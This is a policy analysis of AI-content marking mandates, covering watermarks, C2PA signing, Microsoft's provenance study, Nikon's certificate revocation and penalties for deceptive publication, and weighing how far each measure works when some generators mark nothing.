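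Some tools on the site also run on its cloud service, so users don't have to install anything. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested popular ones and found lax safeguards against sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The group's report, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes an EU ban, planned to take effect on 2 December 2026, on systems designed to make such deepfakes. The ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards, so it could apply to general image-editing tools that a site hosts.

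Users can also reject a restricted model by staying with an older one. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image model whose training data it had filtered to remove adult material. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult-tagged variants of version 1 on Civitai, but only 186 of version 2. Version 1 remained available, so users who wanted adult content did not need to adapt version 2. The researchers also found 19,015 such variants of SDXL, a 2023 release for which Stability AI appears to have resumed training on adult material.

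The same could happen to an open model with a watermark in its weights, because anyone who disliked the watermark could keep using the previous version. But the filter took away something these users wanted, whereas a good watermark leaves the pictures almost unchanged. Differences in quality or design may also explain part of version 2's unpopularity.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can still reduce misuse by making it harder, even when unrestricted models are available. Their figures show that filtering made version 2 much less popular for adult content, but people still had version 1, so the figures don't show that they made less of it overall. Civitai's ban on models of real people fits their view better, because someone casually browsing the site no longer comes across those models and has to know where else to look.

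### What makes switching easier or harder

Most people who use a closed service have little reason to switch. Running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, and models small enough for ordinary hardware are usually weaker than the best closed ones. An inference provider can run a larger open model for them, but if it offers that service in the EU, it has to mark the output. The remaining hosts that don't mark output may be less familiar, less reliable or harder to pay.

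These obstacles matter less to someone who wants something specific and will pay for it. Civitai's request system let people without technical skill hire others to adapt a model for them. Similarly, one person who knows how to remove a marking step can package a version without it for thousands of people who don't.

People's incentive to switch to tools that mark nothing also depends on who can check for marks. Few people can currently check a text watermark. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first, and Anthropic said in August that it was still working out the details of its own detection service. If employers and schools could check every document, people who hide their use of AI would have a much stronger reason to switch. If few people switch in the first few months, that is therefore weak evidence of what they would do once detection became routine.

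Social platforms could have a similar effect on people who are open about using AI. Axios reports that Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed, and that LinkedIn is testing a button for posts that seem like "AI slop". If platforms identify such content mainly by its marks, creators who leave the marks in place will lose viewers to those who use unmarked tools. Substack has instead adopted a detector from Pangram, which looks for typical AI phrasing without needing a watermark. Switching to an unmarked tool gives less protection against that kind of detector, although the detector can make mistakes.

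### How much displacement would cancel the gain?

A marking duty can increase the amount of marked content even if some users leave. Suppose closed services voluntarily mark 80% of their output, and a duty raises this to 95%. If a share d of that output then moves to tools that mark nothing, the overall marking rate becomes 0.95 × (1 − d). It falls back to 80% when

d = 1 − 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 16%

About a sixth of the output would therefore have to move to unmarked tools before the duty reduced the amount of marked content. A loss as large as Pornhub's would far exceed that level if most of it went to unmarked tools. Nothing published about Claude suggests a loss close to that, although the evidence is thin and comes mostly from Anthropic. A smaller shift would be enough where companies already mark nearly everything, because the duty adds less marking there.

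The displacement claim is well supported for small, motivated groups, such as the people who archived Civitai's deepfake models. For ordinary users of AI tools it remains mostly a prediction, and they have little reason to switch tools over a mark they hardly notice. The risk would grow if honest users began to lose readers, grades or work because of marks, and could easily switch to a tool of similar quality that doesn't mark its output.

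## Which mandates can work while some generators stay outside?

Requiring AI services to mark their output can work for careless users, provided social platforms keep the marks and show them. It does little against determined deceivers, who can run a model that doesn't mark its output. Mandates do more against deceivers when they require signatures in limited settings, such as a newsroom's photo desk, or punish deceptive publication whatever tool produced the content.

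| Design | Whom it must compel | Honest users | Careless users | Determined deceivers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking by closed services | AI companies | Small edits may get an AI label | Covers most of what they make | Easy to avoid | Weak marks; local models |
| Marking by inference providers | Probably hundreds of hosts | Same | Covers hosted open models | Avoidable with a local copy | Hosts that regulators cannot find or reach |
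| Duties on model hosting platforms | A few large sites | May lose some small projects | Fewer chances to find an unmarked tool | An inconvenience | Existing copies and other sites |
| Keeping and showing marks | Large social platforms | Can see which pictures disclose AI | Labels reach their viewers | No effect if there is no mark | Misread labels; editable metadata |
| Signing by cameras and publishers | Camera makers; publishers mostly volunteer | Can show where real pictures came from | Little effect | Need a false credential | Flawed devices; photographs of screens |
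| Signatures required in one setting | Whoever submits material there | Need a tool or a manual check | Unsigned items get a check | Need a false credential or must fool a reviewer | Stops at the edge of the setting |
| Penalties for deceptive publication | The person who publishes | Little effect if the law is narrow | Little effect without intent | Deters those whom police can find | Anonymous or foreign publishers |

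### Duties on providers, hosts and platforms

A law that requires every large provider to mark its output reduces a competitive risk that companies cannot easily remove on their own. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company that marks its output early may lose users to competitors that don't. They also point out that a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not the watermark works. The law would not fix this unless somebody tested the marks.

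Nemecek and colleagues ran a small test of Google's text watermark on one of Google's open models. The detector found the watermark in four of five original passages and in none of the ten paraphrases and summaries. Five prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and even the best original scored only 0.5267 against a threshold of 0.52. But the test shows how a company could truthfully say it marks all its text while readers could detect few of the marks. The researchers propose that independent auditors test every company's marks against the same set of edits, without needing access to its secret keys.

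Extending the duty to inference providers removes the most convenient way to get unmarked output from a large open model. But Young and colleagues expect people to create more content offline on their own devices, which would reduce the share of content that any duty on providers can cover.

A duty on model hosting platforms makes unmarked tools harder to find but cannot recall existing copies. After Civitai banned models of real people, thousands reappeared on Hugging Face, some under uninformative names. The Council on Foreign Relations essay describes a technique that might help with such re-uploads, in which a developer plants a secret key in a language model that still identifies the model after further training. A host that checked for these keys could recognise a known model under a new name. The technique identifies the model itself, so it would not help anyone who has only a picture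 or text.

The earlier calculation suggested that coverage would improve most if social platforms kept and showed marks. But a badly written requirement could make them display false information. Young and colleagues warn that California's wording may lead platforms to show ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records. Someone could change the date on a photograph of an old flood, and the platform would present the flood as new. Platforms could avoid this by showing dates and places only when they come from signed records.

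Visible marks on the picture have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study by Young and colleagues, points out that people can forge these marks, and that viewers who trust them may not look for a more reliable record.

Labels also have a limited effect on what people do. According to the literature review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how content was made, which is the kind provenance mandates produce, with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. Labels that mentioned possible harm were better at discouraging sharing.

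### What Microsoft's study tested

Young and colleagues examined how signed records, watermarks and fingerprints work together on images, audio and video. They listed the possible results of a check and judged each one, but did not measure how often each occurs. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates the file and signs it on its own servers, applies all three methods, and keeps databases that link each watermark and fingerprint to a stored copy of the signed record.

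The checker first looks for a record in the file, which may match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. It then looks for a watermark, with five possible results:

- The watermark leads to a stored record that matches the file.
- It leads to a stored record that does not match.
- It leads to a record that is missing from the database.
- The checker finds no watermark.
- The checker cannot reach the watermark detector.

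The fingerprint search has the same five kinds of result. This gives 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, 60 of which the study lists as possible.

| Signed record in the file | Combinations | High confidence | Low | Lowest | Origin cannot be established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the file | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not match | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 12 |

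A matching record is enough on its own, even if the watermark has disappeared. In the other four high-confidence cases, the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. This helps when a website removes the record from the flooded-street picture but leaves the picture data unchanged. If the website also re-compresses the picture, confidence drops to low.

The two lower rows of the table are identical, so a record that does not match the file is worth no more than a missing one. This makes sense because anyone can copy a record from one picture and attach it to another.

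Fingerprints alone never receive a high-confidence rating, even when one leads to a stored record whose hash matches exactly. This seems too strict, since an exact match should be equally convincing however the checker found the record. One possible justification is that an exact copy should still contain its watermark, so a missing watermark suggests an error or an attack. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review fingerprint matches, because the searches can return false ones.

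Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record, watermark or fingerprint until more companies adopt the system, so the 20 high-confidence results do not mean that a third of checks would succeed. Even with high confidence, they vouch for the accuracy of the signer's statements only when the file was both generated and signed on a trusted company's servers.

These conclusions suit Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and sells cloud computing, but the reasoning about hashes holds regardless of who presents it. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow the study's recommendations.

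The team also considered how far the three methods might reduce 14 kinds of harm, including extortion, harassment, phishing and disinformation. According to an internal analysis, using several methods could add to the benefit, though none was likely to help much with some of the harms. Young and colleagues do not name those harms or give figures, but the finding is a reason not to rely on marking alone.

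### Devices outside a provider's control

Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline device cannot provide high-confidence records, because its owner can interfere with the signing. Manufacturers can use existing technology to make interference harder, by storing the key in a protected chip and running the program that writes the record in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the processor.

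Controlling what goes into the enclave is harder, because an enclave that works correctly could still sign an AI-generated picture that another program has described as a photograph. To prevent this on a personal computer, developers would have to move parts of their applications into the enclave, limit which programs can use it, and stop users from adding their own statements. These measures would make authenticity credentials more reliable, but they could not force a local generator to add an AI disclosure.

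Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets a signing certificate show the security level of the device or program that signed. A platform could then give less weight to a signature from a laptop than to one from a data centre. Young and colleagues worry that each platform will handle these levels differently and confuse viewers. They still want secure signing to be widely available on local devices, because people in dangerous places may not have a reliable internet connection.

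In Apple's Reference Image system, the camera sensor adds the first signature, before the phone's operating system can alter the pixel data. The phone also collects a signed time stamp from Apple before the picture and another afterwards, so the photograph must date from between the two. Phones request a new time stamp every 15 minutes on average, but if a phone has been offline for six hours when it takes a picture, the two time stamps will be at least six hours apart. That would usually be precise enough for an insurance claim, but perhaps not for a dispute about which side attacked first at a protest.

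### When Nikon revoked its certificates

The flaw behind Nikon's 2025 certificate revocation shows what can go wrong with signing in a camera. Nikon launched its signing service on 27 August, mainly for media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust, and confirmed a problem eight days later.

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in a certified camera that let it sign a picture taken with an uncertified one. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a dog flying a plane. The signature was genuine because the camera had made it with its own key, even though its sensor had not captured the picture.

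Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Genuine photographs that customers had already signed also lost their proof of origin, because the signatures didn't show which pictures had been signed by exploiting the flaw.

Revoking the certificates also did not fully work. PetaPixel found that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the pictures. The pictures failed once Horshack turned on the revocation check. Nikon could not fix this alone, because other people maintained the tools. The service was still off almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

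Horshack made the flaw public, but someone less honest could have exploited it secretly. Anyone who relies on camera signatures therefore needs both a checker that looks for revocations and another way to test whether a picture is authentic.

Even a camera that works as designed can photograph a fake on a screen. InfoQ reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's system. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses it by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video.

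### Requiring signatures in one setting

An organisation that receives pictures for a particular purpose can ask for signatures with much less harm to honest people than a social platform would cause. It usually knows who is sending the pictures and can give them a way to sign. If a picture arrives unsigned, staff can check it before anyone loses a sale, a payment or an audience.

A mandate can work for news intake even while some generators stay outside it. Canon (2026) launched a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that covers two of its professional cameras. It issues certificates, adds trusted time stamps and checks a picture's history up to publication. The news agency Reuters tested the cameras before the launch and found that they reliably produced authenticated records. If a regular contributor sends an unsigned picture from an older camera, an editor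 can call and ask for the frames taken just before and after it.

A newsroom that requires signed pictures can still leave freelancers with the cost. Canon charges to activate signing on its cameras, and the newsroom should pay that fee for the freelancers it depends on. It should also accept unsigned pictures from the public after checking them, since it cannot give every witness a signing camera in advance.

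An invented example from insurance shows how much checking this might take. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs of damage each month, of which 200 are fake. It offers customers a free app that signs pictures as they take them, and 90% of honest customers use it. If none of the fakes gets a signature, the insurer receives 1,180 unsigned photographs:

980 genuine + 200 fake = 1,180

About 17% of the unsigned photographs are fake, compared with 2% of all photographs. Refusing every unsigned photograph would still be unfair, because 83% are genuine. But if each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 197 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. Staff could ask for another photograph or send someone to look at the damage.

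A social platform could not do the same. With ten million uploads a day and the same mix of pictures as the earlier feed, about 8.4 million would be unsigned. Checking each for ten minutes would take 1.4 million hours of work a day.

The insurer should not approve signed claims automatically either. If half the fraudsters get a signature by photographing a screen, about 1.1% of signed photographs are fake. Some claims will also include real photographs of damage the customer caused on purpose. The signature helps the insurer decide where to look first but does not replace the usual checks. A credential can also speed up those checks. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) explains that Apple's Photos app shows the reference image beside the main photo, so a reviewer can see what changed.

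Other settings fit less neatly:

- **Political advertising.** Advertisers have accounts and pay for their ads, so a platform could require a signature that names the organisation responsible and a statement about AI use. A small campaign would need a free way to sign. The requirement would make false statements easier to punish, but it might not weaken the ads. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, AI-written arguments were about as persuasive with a label as without one. A campaign's supporters could also post the same video as ordinary users, outside the rule.
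- **Court evidence.** The parties are known and a court can question the person who filmed something. But nobody knows in advance who will witness a crime, so courts cannot supply the means to sign. A valid signature could support a recording, and a missing one could prompt questions about where it came from. Excluding all unsigned recordings would cause the harm to victims of abuse that WITNESS fears.
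- **Defence suppliers.** *CSI Content Credentials*, government guidance from January 2025, includes defence contractors and national security systems among those that need to adopt standard provenance practices. A government could require signatures in its contracts and give suppliers time to prepare.

The advantage disappears if the organisation stops checking refused items. If an insurer rejects every unsigned photograph to save money, customers with older phones fare about as badly as they would on a platform that strictly distrusts unsigned content by default. Rules for these settings should therefore guarantee submitters a free manual review of refused items.

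### Penalties for the deception itself

The Council on Foreign Relations essay argues that governments should regulate the harms from AI content, such as sexual images made without consent. This approach does not depend on which generator made the content, because an image from a local model can hurt the victim as much as one from a closed service.

Penalties discourage a calculating deceiver only if the expected punishment exceeds the gain:

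p × F > G

A penalty deters a faker only if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. If a fake brings in $5,000 and the penalty is $50,000, the chance of punishment has to exceed 10%. For an anonymous account in a country that does not cooperate with investigators, the chance may be close to zero, and then even a very large fine will make little difference.

Marks and account records can increase p for fakes from closed services. Deceivers who use a local model still have to publish the result, so even when the picture doesn't identify them, they may be identified through a platform account, a payment or a phone call.

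Lawmakers have to define deception carefully, because satire and honest mistakes can also mislead people. Someone who posts a fake picture of a flood as a joke may not intend to deceive anyone, and an AI label is a better response than a fine. Penalties are more suitable for someone who uses the same picture to collect donations for invented victims.

The essay also calls for holding platforms accountable if they enable the creation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because they can filter their training data and outputs. Like the EU's ban on systems made for sexual deepfakes, this would apply to companies that provide the tools as well as the people who use them.

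### Tiered defences and false assurance

The Council on Foreign Relations essay supports a tiered defence that combines watermarks with other ways to detect AI content, measures built into models, and laws against particular harms. The essay argues that watermarking is worthwhile because it makes it harder for the average user to deceive people, though it expects only a minimal effect on sophisticated adversaries. The layers are useful together because they fail in different ways. For example, a local model can leave out the watermark, but a detector may still recognise features of its images.

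Detectors also have serious limits. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95% accurate on content that comes from known generators and hasn't been altered to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70% on difficult tests, and in which attacks cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 30% in some cases. Developers can defend against some attacks. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on manipulated images reduced one attack's success rate from 41% to 2%.

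The main objection to partial marking is that it gives false assurance. The essay itself warns that people may assume unmarked output from open models is real. Young and colleagues see a similar problem with detectors, because the more reliable a detector becomes, the more people will trust its mistakes.

The earlier feed of 1,000 pictures shows how a second layer can help. At 50% coverage, 850 pictures have no disclosure: 700 photographs, 120 ordinary AI pictures and 30 from deceivers. Suppose the platform runs a detector on these 850 pictures, and it catches 70% of the ordinary AI pictures but only 30% of the deceivers', and wrongly flags 2% of the photographs.

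| What the platform uses | Pictures with no label | AI-made share of those | Deceivers' share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 30% | 3.0% |
| Marks | 850 | 18% | 3.5% |
| Marks and a detector | 743 | 8% | 2.8% |

Adding the detector as a second layer weakens the objection but does not remove it. The share of deliberate fakes among unlabelled pictures falls below its original level, though the detector also wrongly flags 14 photographs. However, 21 of the 30 deceptive pictures still have no label, and viewers may now trust them more because the platform labels most other AI pictures.

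The labelling experiments described earlier suggest that any false assurance is small compared with the effect of the labels. False assurance is therefore a weak reason to abandon marking duties, but it gives platforms a stronger reason to explain that a picture without an AI label may still be AI-made, and to avoid calling such a picture "verified" or "real".

Nemecek and colleagues warn of another danger, that governments will treat marking as a substitute for harder measures. They propose keeping the duty to mark but adding common technical standards, independent audits and enforcement. Audits would show whether marks survive ordinary editing. They should also include pictures from local models that don't mark their output, so that the published results show how much AI content the system misses.
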